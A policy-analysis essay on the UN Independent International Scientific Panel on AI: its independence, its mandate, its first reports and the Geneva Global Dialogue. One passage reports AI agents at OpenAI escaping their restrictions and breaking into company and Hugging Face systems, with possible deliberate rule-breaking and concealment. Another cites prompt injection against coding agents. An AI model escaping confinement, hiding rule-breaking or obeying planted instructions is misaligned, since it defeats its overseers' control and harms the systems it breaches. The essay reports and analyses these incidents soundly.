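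The Assembly relied on disclosure instead. Every candidate had to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. No clause requires the Panel to publish the declarations, names anyone to review them, or stops a member from drafting a passage about their own employer.

The European Union's delegate raised this problem when the Panel's Co-Chairs first briefed the General Assembly, on 19 June 2026. The fullest record of that session, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), is machine-generated and garbles some names, but the substance is clear enough. Maria Ressa answered by describing three safeguards, none of which outsiders can check: members disclose their interests continuously, the Panel strictly limits who can enter its meetings or see its documents,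 and members raise any worry about undue influence with one another.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made that complaint the day after the first Dialogue closed. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Panel's report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The Panel's report names the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The researchers did not call this evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

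The UN Panel could copy the disclosure practices of any of three other expert bodies without a new resolution. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, while the climate panel keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The EU's panel of AI experts is a closer parallel, and the European Commission publishes its members' declarations of interest.

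The absence of public declarations became more awkward in September, when the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Itemised declarations would at least let readers judge how serious such ties are.

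### Existing research and informal advice

The Panel's basic task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Synthesis means combining the results of many studies, and analysis means assessing how good each study is and why some disagree. Recalculating published data would presumably count as analysis, but running new tests on a model, or commissioning a university to run them, would not.

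The resolution does not define "research" or limit the Panel to peer-reviewed journals. Such a limit would exclude much of the important work in AI, since companies and institutes often publish on their own websites. The resolution's only standard is "scientific credibility and rigour", and the members decide what meets it. Indonesia's delegate observed in June that research on AI in developing countries remains limited, and the Panel can do little about that beyond pointing out the gap.

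The members divided the reading among seven working groups, which Yoshua Bengio described to the Assembly. They cover:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

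A safety institute's test results could go to the science or security working group, and a company's safety framework could go to the group on management and governance. Members chose their own groups, but every member can read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. The whole Panel met weekly while writing the preliminary report. After an in-person meeting in Madrid in April, a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group made the urgent editorial decisions.

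The resolution also lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so a researcher from an AI safety institute could explain a result or comment on a draft if members ask. Because these consultations are informal, no outside body has a seat, a right to reply or a guaranteed hearing. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a regular mechanism for consulting experts and stakeholders. The EU's delegate asked how the Panel would keep such contacts transparent and free of bias while working with other AI initiatives, and the UK's delegate asked how it would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report.

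Bengio also leads that report, so he knows its contents without a formal channel, and the Panel can hardly overlook it. As a Panel member, he must disclose this role as a professional interest, because he has a stake in how the Panel rates the report.

### What the Panel may say, and to whom

The phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" has a history in climate science, where assessments describe the likely results of different policies without choosing among them. "Companies that set a risk threshold before training a model were more likely to delay its release" would be a finding, if the evidence supported it. "Governments should require companies to set thresholds" would be a recommendation. A conditional statement would probably be acceptable, such as "If a government wants to slow the release of dangerous models, thresholds set in advance are among the few measures with evidence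 behind them." Climate scientists often write sentences of this kind.

Governments disagree on how much they want from the Panel. In June, Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China hoped for practical and effective recommendations. India, though it had aligned itself with the G77's statement, asked the Panel to avoid "policy prescription" and keep strictly to its mandate. Bengio said the Panel makes no recommendations because it would quickly become politicised if it did, and that weighing values and preferences is the Dialogue's job.

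The resolution provides for one yearly "summary report including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of the report. The Panel has read this as permission to publish them separately, and issued the first in September 2026, about a security breach that summer. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke warns that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Briefs are still the more useful format for outside bodies, because a safety institute's test of a new model may be out of date by the next July or May.

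The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue and also answers questions from the General Assembly. At the first such exchange, in June, speakers for groups of countries had five minutes each and speakers for single countries had three. Delegates could comment and suggest topics, but could not change the report. The EU proposed nine subjects for briefs, including cybersecurity and the malicious use of AI by non-state actors.

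Such suggestions may count for more than the resolution implies. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This was a voluntary offer, since under the resolution the Panel alone decides which briefs are necessary. Governments could use it to ask the Panel whether a club commitment works, without negotiating any text about the commitment. The Panel did not specify whether one government could make such a request or whether it would have to come from the Assembly. If the Panel accepts every request, it will give up some control of its own agenda.

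### How three kinds of input would fare

If an AI safety institute publishes a test in which a frontier model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, the Panel can cite it as existing research without asking anyone. Its members would need to consider whether ten attempts are enough, whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, whether another institute got a similar result, and whether the model might have recognised that it was in a test. They could then report that models of this class sometimes succeed at such attacks and say how sure they are. They could not rerun the test, and if the institute described its method vaguely, they could only ask informally for details or give the result little weight.

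Now suppose that the institute ran the same test before the model's release, under an agreement with the developer, and kept the result private. The resolution gives the Panel no right to see the result, so it can only ask the institute, which may have promised the developer secrecy. The EU's own experts have a stronger position because the AI Act lets them ask the European Commission to request information from the developer of a general-purpose model.

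An institute that wanted to help would still have reasons to refuse. The Panel's members agreed that all 40 of them could see every working group's drafts, which helps prevent silos but makes it harder to keep secrets. Telling one working group how a model breached a network would mean telling people from China, Russia, the United States and 34 other countries. Even if the institute shared the result, the Panel would struggle to use it, because readers could not check a finding that rests on an unpublished test. The practical value would be indirect, since the result might lead members to look harder for published evidence of the same thing, or to list the question among the gaps in what the public knows.

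The same problem arises inside the Panel, whose members from Meta and Google DeepMind may know of unpublished tests at their own companies. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their employers, but they are still bound by any confidentiality agreements they have signed.

The Panel can report a company's promise to stop at a risk threshold as a fact about company behaviour, though the promise itself is not research. It did this in the preliminary report, in a passage on developers who restrict models above thresholds they set themselves. Members could then research whether companies have published their thresholds, whether any model has crossed one, whether the company then held it back, and whether outsiders could tell. This assessment would fit best in a brief on the effectiveness of AI governance instruments, which the preliminary report lists as a possible topic.

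The Panel may not endorse the promise, ask other companies to make it, or decide where the threshold should be. The last limit is less clear-cut because a threshold combines a scientific question, how likely a model is to help someone cause mass harm, with a political one, how much of that risk the public should tolerate. The Panel could estimate the risk that remains under a company's threshold without judging whether that risk is acceptable.

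A citation by the panel does not confer official approval. The preliminary report carries a disclaimer that mentioning a company, or an action taken by states, implies no endorsement by the United Nations. A company could still boast that a UN panel had cited its safety framework, and many readers would not see the disclaimer.

### Speed without governments' approval

The obvious comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help decide what its reports will cover, review the drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They approve it by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The scientists keep control of the underlying assessment. Governments also approve the summaries of a similar body for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES).

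The procedure is slow. According to Oweke, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle takes three. The AI Panel published its preliminary report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. No government had approved the report. The UN secretariat supports the Panel but does not direct its scientific work.

Governments don't approve the AI Panel's text line by line, which makes it easier for outside work to enter as evidence. In a line-by-line session, a sentence on company risk thresholds might well stall because some governments would object that a handful of companies wrote them in Seoul. On the AI Panel, only members can strike it out. But governments find it hard to dispute a climate summary in negotiations once they have approved it, whereas a government that dislikes the AI Panel's account of frontier risks can truthfully say that it never agreed to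 it.

Oweke, who negotiated for the G77 on AI, describes the talks that led to this arrangement. Developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating the Panel's experts, and what Oweke calls a tenuous link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. The richer countries of the global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies and distance from the UN's own agencies, which compete for AI mandates and donors' money. Since Oweke spoke for one side, calling the link tenuous may be a little generous to the G77.

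Governments failed to settle how the Panel should operate and adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of all member states, which adopts rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, approval and decision-making. The AI Panel has no plenary of states and began with no rules of procedure. Its Co-Chairs, with up to three Vice-Chairs, have to write the rules and then apply them.

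The members made some of these rules under pressure. In Madrid they considered what would happen if one of them tried to block the whole report because they rejected one conclusion. They decided that each member would read the final text and either sign off or register a disagreement, which would appear at the end of the report. No one could veto what most members supported. Bengio said nobody registered a disagreement. The report instead claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point.

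Ressa told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should have shown its disagreements, since documenting them is part of its stated purpose. They have a point, particularly where the evidence comes from interested parties. If members disagree about how far to trust a developer's test of its own model, citing the test without mentioning the disagreement hides what a ministry needs to know. The researchers asked the Panel to publish its method for weighing evidence and handling minority views.

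### The Oxford alternative

While the talks were still under way, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise between the climate model and full independence. Their paper for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, described a panel with two main layers. An Advisory Council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the list of experts and the annual report. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would write that report, drawing on four working groups.

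The experts' text would be the default. Any state on the Council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. The proposal treats the IPCC's consensus rule as unsuitable for an annual report on such a broad range of issues. It predicts that governments would take the findings more seriously, and publicise them more, if they had some part in approving them.

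| | Time per assessment | Role of governments in the text | Who sets the rules of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Panel | One year | Comments at the General Assembly, up to twice a year | The Panel itself |
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Plenary of all member states |
| IPBES | Three years | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Plenary of all member states |
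| Oxford proposal | One year, with working-group reports every six months | 40 elected states approve the report; 27 can amend it | Main voting rules written into the design |

The Oxford design would have been better in some respects for commitments made by smaller groups. It included a working group on AI capabilities and risks, a subject the adopted resolution leaves to the members' discretion. That group would have drawn on the work of AI safety institutes and the OECD, and might have proposed thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk. The adopted Panel could discuss such thresholds, but recommending one would be hard to reconcile with its mandate.

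Its independence rules were also much stricter. The Expert Committee would have excluded anyone who currently works for a company or government, or earns substantial consulting fees from one. The Panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce could not have sat on it, though each working group could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. The rule would also have barred most staff of AI safety institutes, because they are government employees. The people who know most about testing frontier models would therefore have had to contribute from outside the committee, as they do now.

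Under the voting rule, 14 states could have protected a passage on the Seoul thresholds against the other 26, since an amendment needs 27 votes. But if consensus failed, the final report would also have needed a two-thirds majority, so 14 states that disliked the passage could have blocked approval of the whole report.

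## What the Panel's first publications took from outside bodies

The Panel published its first two assessments in 2026, a preliminary report on 1 July and a thematic brief on 21 September. Frontier AI is prominent in both, although resolution 79/325 never mentions it. The Panel also took a good deal from outside bodies for the preliminary report, but nearly all of it was research or company documents. It cited none of the texts that governments agreed at the AI summits or in the G7.

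### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote the report in about three months, and it runs to 58 pages with 386 references. The longest chapter has one section for each of the Panel's seven working groups. One finding from each gives an idea of the range:

- On AI science, capabilities have not stopped improving and may be speeding up. On one index that combines about 40 tests, they have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before.
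- On health, education and farming, AI built for a single task has the best-documented benefits. In a Turkish trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students, those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but underperformed in a later assessment.
- On the economy, forecasts differ enormously. One economist expects AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.
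- On security, attackers who hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.
- On human rights and information, extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and its false claims persuade people as well as its true ones.
- On culture and child safety, at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, well ahead of any evidence that this is safe.
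- On governance, more than 40 types of instrument exist, and they rarely come with any measurement of whether they work.

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

The report covers much besides frontier AI. In another chapter, the members set out eight findings that cut across the seven fields. Three concern how hard frontier models are to test, how few companies build them, and what changes when they act as agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Three deal with unequal access and the conditions under which poorer countries benefit, and two with public information and human rights. Frontier AI and unequal access get about four pages each, and rights and information slightly less.

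In other ways the report puts the most capable models first. The members call general-purpose systems "the main topic of this report". They also say the Panel has a mandate to assess "the state, risks and capabilities of AI", which overstates what the Assembly asked for, because the negotiators had removed "capabilities" from the mandate in May 2025.

The finding on who builds frontier models probably connects the two agendas more than any other. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of them. Delegates worried about dangerous models can use these figures to identify the few places where safeguards have to work, while delegates worried about development can use them to explain why most governments depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect.

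The members warn that any snapshot of the field will need revision. They cite an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace holds, that length will have at least doubled by the next annual report in May 2027.

The Panel also had to decide what its limit to non-military matters excludes. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. But it lists the misuse of such technologies by non-State actors among the subjects on which the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions. On that reading, a company's test of whether its chatbot could help a private person make a biological weapon falls within the mandate.

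### Evidence, examples and norms

The members come closest to the Seoul commitments in a sentence on developers that restrict models above risk thresholds. They support it with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are the kind of document that companies promised in Seoul to publish, but they do not mention the promise. They object that the developers set the thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification, and cite two Anthropic documents about a model that the company withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. A ministry that relied on this passage would learn that thresholds exist but not that companies had pledged to governments to set them. The pledge is the part a diplomat could use, because other states can ask about it.

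The Panel's members cite OECD work often, mostly as evidence. They use its research on competition in AI infrastructure, on teachers, and on how 23 countries deal with disinformation, and they point to its database of AI incidents as an example of monitoring. They do not cite the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. This is unfortunate, because companies use the framework to describe how they test their models, and the members complain that outsiders see only the test data developers choose to share.

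The Panel's members write that building national and regional safety institutes "may help to build capacity". They never attribute a test result to an institute. For measurements of frontier models, they rely mainly on METR and Epoch AI, two research groups outside government.

The Panel's members mention the summits once, in the governance section, as places to talk. They list Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi alongside conferences such as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, followed by standards bodies, the OECD's AI partnership, the network of safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They call each of these "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and describe a UN-based platform as a promising option that would complement them. "Partial" is a fair description of their membership, but "ad hoc" is a little harsh for four summits in just over two years, when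 the UN's own Dialogue meets for two days a year.

The Panel does not use any of these outputs as a standard for judging anyone's conduct. The members come closest when they write that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with softer tools, including "voluntary developer commitments". This endorses the whole category, which includes Seoul and Hiroshima, rather than any particular commitment. They cite even a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, only to support the descriptive claim that the main governance problem has moved from harmful content to the systems that spread it.

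The Panel's members do not explain why the summit texts are missing. The mandate to synthesise research may be enough to explain it, since a declaration is not research. Tact may also have played a part. The members repeat a figure from the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries are outside the main discussions on AI governance, and it would have been awkward to cite that figure in a report that took texts agreed by small groups as its starting point.

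### The International AI Safety Report

The members rely on the International AI Safety Report much more than on the other products of the summits, and it is the only one that contains research. They cite its 2026 edition seven times and a 2025 update once, to support statements about what drives progress in AI, society's dependence on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety, and the misuse of open models.

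The Panel's members also took their main argument from the International AI Safety Report. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act early on little evidence or wait for more, when it may be too late to act. The Panel's executive summary presents this without a reference, as is usual, but the governance section credits the Safety Report. The members also cite the Safety Report's 2025 update for the risk that models could help people make biological weapons, but they describe it as "recent evaluation standards". The update is a review of research and sets no standards, so readers could wrongly conclude that such standards exist.

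The two reports use similar methods, since both synthesise published work and neither needs governments to approve its text. They differ more in who backs them. The details of the older report come from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

| | International AI Safety Report | The Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Countries at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
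| Who wrote it | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as Co-Chairs |
| Part played by governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | The Assembly appointed the members |
| Subject | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Latest edition | February 2026 | July 2026; next report due for the Dialogue in May 2027 |

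The British government is still the publisher in practice. The preprint version by Bengio and 91 co-authors (2026) has a report number from the UK's science and technology department.

The two reports mostly agree on frontier risks. Both describe rapid progress, tests that lag behind it, and the difficulty of keeping control of autonomous systems. The Panel adds subjects that a report on general-purpose AI has little reason to cover, such as crop forecasting, disease screening with purpose-built tools, and machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". It also gives more attention to benefits and who gets them. The International AI Safety Report covers one subject, so it has far more room for technical detail on risks and safeguards.

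The Panel has so far adopted the older report's framing and repeated some of its conclusions, with credit. That is sensible for a team with three months and a very wide brief, and it took the material to 193 governments, with an executive summary in all six official UN languages. But a ministry should be careful about counting the Panel and the older report as separate confirmations of the same finding, because Bengio leads both and in several places the Panel cites the older report as its evidence.

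The shared leadership has also drawn criticism. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". It argues that this definition hides the people who decide what the machines do, and traces it to Bengio's concern with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). It warns that governments without their own experts may have no other frame of reference. The definition does largely leave out people, but elsewhere the Panel directly blames developers, for example by attributing chatbot flattery to designs meant to prolong conversations.

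The two are more likely to compete over experts' time and governments' attention than over conclusions. Britain's question in June about how the Panel would avoid duplication is still a good one, as the older series does not seem about to end. On 20 February, eight days after the Assembly appointed him to the Panel, Bengio spoke at a session on the report in New Delhi and pledged continued support for such assessments, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). He named autonomous agents as the main new risk since the previous edition, and seven months later the Panel chose the same subject for its first brief.

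### The brief on OpenAI's agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises the members' assessment of the incidents. They drew on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research.

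The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said it requires three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together in a real system in this incident.

In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two explanations. The first is that the company overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The second, which the Panel considers more serious, is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody chose, and that agents may then break safety rules on purpose and hide it. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once agents understand it well enough to plan around it. The Panel did not estimate how likely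 a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It found only that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

The members also found that such failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is an argument for pooling information internationally. The network of safety institutes and the OECD's incident database would be obvious places to start, but the Panel's summary mentions neither. It draws instead on industries such as aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity, which learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, cautioned that these practices may not be enough for agents that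 are harder to monitor.

The brief is the best evidence so far of how freely the Panel can take up frontier risks. In July the members listed subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Loss of control was not on the list, but they had left the list open. Within three months they took up loss of control ahead of the listed subjects, and they published the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. They did not need any government's agreement. A brief naming one American company would have been much harder to publish if negotiators had controlled the agenda.

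That freedom has practical limits. The members could analyse the incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it and METR had investigated it. If a company kept a similar failure quiet, they would have little existing research to synthesise. The choice of subject also depends on who sits on the Panel, and later members could ignore frontier agents without breaking any rule.

Three of the Umeå researchers who had criticised the preliminary report think the Panel used its freedom badly. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question why the Panel chose this case and why it treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model. They see a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already provides a remedy, and fear that governments will now look for technical fixes to what they consider company misconduct.

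The objection has some force, because the Panel gave the corporate explanation second place and its summary does not mention liability. But the safeguards it reviewed are not all technical, since incident reporting and independent scrutiny are duties for organisations. In July it had also written that liability rules need to account for who controls an agent. The two explanations are compatible in any case, because a company can be negligent in how it confines an agent that has learned to do things nobody wanted.

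### Why the Panel does not recommend policy

The Co-Chairs argue that the ban on prescribing policy is a good rule. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports that at the July launch Bengio repeated the warning about politicisation that he had given the Assembly, and added that recommendations would contaminate the Panel's role as a source of evidence. Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, says the Co-Chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. A baseline is useful in a negotiation only if all sides accept it. Two states had already voted against the Panel's membership, and a list of policies would have given others a reason to reject its science.

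The drawback is that the members can describe a problem at length without proposing a remedy. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits them with confronting the concentration of power in AI more directly than earlier UN documents did, but faults them for proposing no reform that would redistribute control over computing power, data or talent.

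The members do not keep strictly to the limit. They write in the preliminary report that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that the most urgent shift required is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. These are in effect broad recommendations. The Panel describes its September brief as containing no recommendations, yet the UN's news service presented it as a call for action, in a story that Global Issues carried as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Lu's statement in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" probably encouraged this.

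The planned brief on governance instruments and the evaluation of their effectiveness is the most promising one for the club commitments. The members report that they have already made an inventory of corporate, national and international instruments. They found that some have no means of measurement and others measure only inputs.

This distinction would be useful to apply to the Seoul and Hiroshima commitments. The 25 company reports in the OECD's first round and the number of companies with a published safety framework are inputs. Outcomes would include a company delaying or altering a model because the model had crossed a threshold, or companies that made a promise having fewer serious incidents than those that did not.

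Outcomes like these are hard to establish. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the frameworks they have today are little evidence of what the summit achieved. Companies also decide internally whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Panel's members might well conclude that nobody can tell whether the commitments work. Even that finding would help a government that wants better reporting, because it could cite the finding instead of arguing the point itself.

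Members could begin with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments and has a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Members could ask whether any of those thresholds covered what the agents did, and whether the company followed its framework. They could answer both questions without telling anyone what to do. The preliminary report gives no date for the brief, which would be most useful before the Dialogue in May 2027.

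### Whether the Panel has shown its independence

Readers will accept such a judgement only if they trust the people making it. In July Tucker and colleagues argued that the preliminary report leaves open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They criticised the Panel for not disclosing interests, donors and minority views. These complaints concern procedure, but the report's content also supports their case.

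The Panel explains its scientific independence in one short paragraph. Its members are UN "experts on mission", a status with its own conduct rules, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This does not address the more common problem of a member whose employer makes a product under discussion.

The report's list of members gives names and nationalities but not employers, so a reader cannot see where this difficulty might arise. In the section on health, for example, the members write that an AI assistant in a national health app diagnosed patients with 93% accuracy and beat a comparable foreign product. They do not name the assistant, but their reference is a trade magazine's article on a tool from the health business of Sber, the group around the Russian bank Sberbank, where Panel member Andrei Neznamov works. Two of the four safety frameworks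 they cite come from Google DeepMind, where another member, Joëlle Barral, leads research. The Panel does not say who drafted what, and both members may have had no part in these passages. A table of affiliations and a note on recusals would have settled the matter.

The report gives more detail on the help the members received from the UN. Three people from the United Nations University supported the editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on substance. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including its telecommunication agency, its human rights office and its educational and cultural organisation. The Panel does not explain what the rapporteurs did. This omission matters because several of these agencies run AI programmes, and governments had wanted the Panel to stay separate from them.

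In its September press release, the Panel answers part of the criticism by ruling out interference by the UN and its secretariat. The release does not mention the donors or the members' employers.

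## How outside initiatives reach the Global Dialogue

The Panel's 40 members decide together what goes into a report, but at the Dialogue a single speaker can bring in a commitment made by a smaller group. Several governments did so at the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Japan and France presented the G7's work, the United Kingdom presented its safety institute, and Australia wanted everyone to build on the AI summits. Pakistan and Bangladesh objected that a few countries were writing rules for all the others. The two Co-Chairs then summarized the speeches and named none of these initiatives in their main conclusions.

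### The agenda and who controls it

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven subjects and up to two days a year, and let the Co-Chairs choose the main topics. Commitments made by smaller groups fit best under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which covers nearly everything companies promised in Seoul. They also fit under interoperability, because a test or reporting form that several countries already use is an obvious starting point for a common one.

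Outside initiatives can enter the Dialogue most easily through the clause on its purpose, where the Assembly asked participants to share best practices and lessons learned. A company that describes how it follows the Hiroshima code is sharing a practice, and the other participants do not have to accept the code.

That clause also commits the Dialogue to serving the Sustainable Development Goals. Nobody in Geneva used this commitment to rule a subject out. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report spoke about bioweapons and loss of control without mentioning development. But the commitment seems to have influenced how governments presented themselves. When the organisers asked Seema Malhotra, a British foreign office minister, about testing methods, she described the UK's AI Security Institute and then moved on to AI tools in more than 40 African languages. In her speech to the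 governments' plenary that afternoon, she mentioned the African language tools but not the institute.

The Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Tammsaar said at a press briefing that they had compressed the seven subjects into four discussions and that two days were not enough for everything (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* matches the four discussions to the paragraphs of the resolution. One minister and one person from outside government led each discussion.

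| Discussion | Subjects it combined | Leaders | Outside work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | Gabon's minister; a co-founder of the company Yellow.ai | The International AI Safety Report on work and society |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open software, data and models | Senegal's minister; the director of the Diplo Foundation | Training by safety institutes; the Seoul promise to hold back risky models |
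| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility of governance approaches | Costa Rica's minister; the head of the Partnership on AI | The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, the institutes' tests |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Spain's minister; the founder of Lawyers Hub | Company reports on the Hiroshima code |

Putting safety and interoperability together helped the smaller groups, whose main argument is that several countries already use their texts. The timetable helped them less. According to the United Nations programme, the discussions ran in pairs, and safety and human rights took place during the same three hours on the second morning, so a government with one delegate had to choose between them.

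### Preparing the first meeting

Tammsaar counted 248 days of work up to the opening day, which puts the start around the end of October 2025. The Co-Chairs consulted governments and others from January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions.

A submission was the easiest way for an outside body to put its work before the Co-Chairs. The OECD sent one, and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, helped a network of organisations prepare others around the time of the New Delhi summit. Earlier, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, had offered "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", the summary of a governance meeting it hosted in July 2025, as a possible input to the Dialogue.

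In April, López told reporters that the process was meant to produce tangible outcomes (Digital Watch, *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*). In May, the Co-Chairs invited governments and others to apply to lead the four discussions (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). Leading a discussion was probably the most valuable role on offer, because the leaders spoke first, summed up at the end and reported back to the plenary. A sponsor of a club commitment could gain more from one of the eight leadership places than from any number of submissions.

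At the closing session, Tammsaar said more than 4,200 participants had registered, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 took part, including over 60 ministers. A researcher from an Indian university centre could not get a visa in the short time she had, so a colleague read her statement on reporting AI incidents. Seven governments on the speakers' list for the safety discussion, including Botswana, Togo and Vietnam, did not speak, for whatever reason. These gaps matter because the meeting's main advantage over the summits is that everybody can come.

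### What the smaller groups brought to the safety discussion

The UN's automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, garbles some names but is a good guide to who raised what. The organisers themselves created an opening to discuss the G7 when the first panel's moderator, Virginia Dignum, asked the Japanese government which existing instruments could serve as building blocks for a common foundation. Dignum, a Sweden-based researcher, criticised the Panel's independence the next day.

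Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, cited the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima code. He said Japan had based its AI law on the OECD principles and was now comparing the Hiroshima code with a framework for advanced models from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. He reported many more similarities than gaps, and attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences. He suggested repeating the comparison with other regions.

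This is a realistic way for a club commitment to spread. Neither side has to adopt the other's text, and a company that satisfies one framework learns what else it must do to satisfy the other. But such a comparison can make two frameworks look more alike than they are. The next speaker, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys, described trying to build an AI tool to match rules from different countries. The tool failed on words such as "transparency", which he said means in one international standard that a model must be explainable, but under the EU's AI Act that a company must keep logs and other evidence. He concluded that anyone matching frameworks has to go two or three levels below the headings, to the individual controls a company must put in place. Iida did not say how deep the Japanese comparison went.

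France's delegate reported the newest G7 result, that 56 companies had signed up to the Hiroshima principles through France's work in the G7, which had met that year in Evian. This figure is not comparable with the 25 reports companies submitted in the OECD's first reporting round, since signing up to principles takes much less effort than describing how one follows them. France also asked for independent evaluation of models before release.

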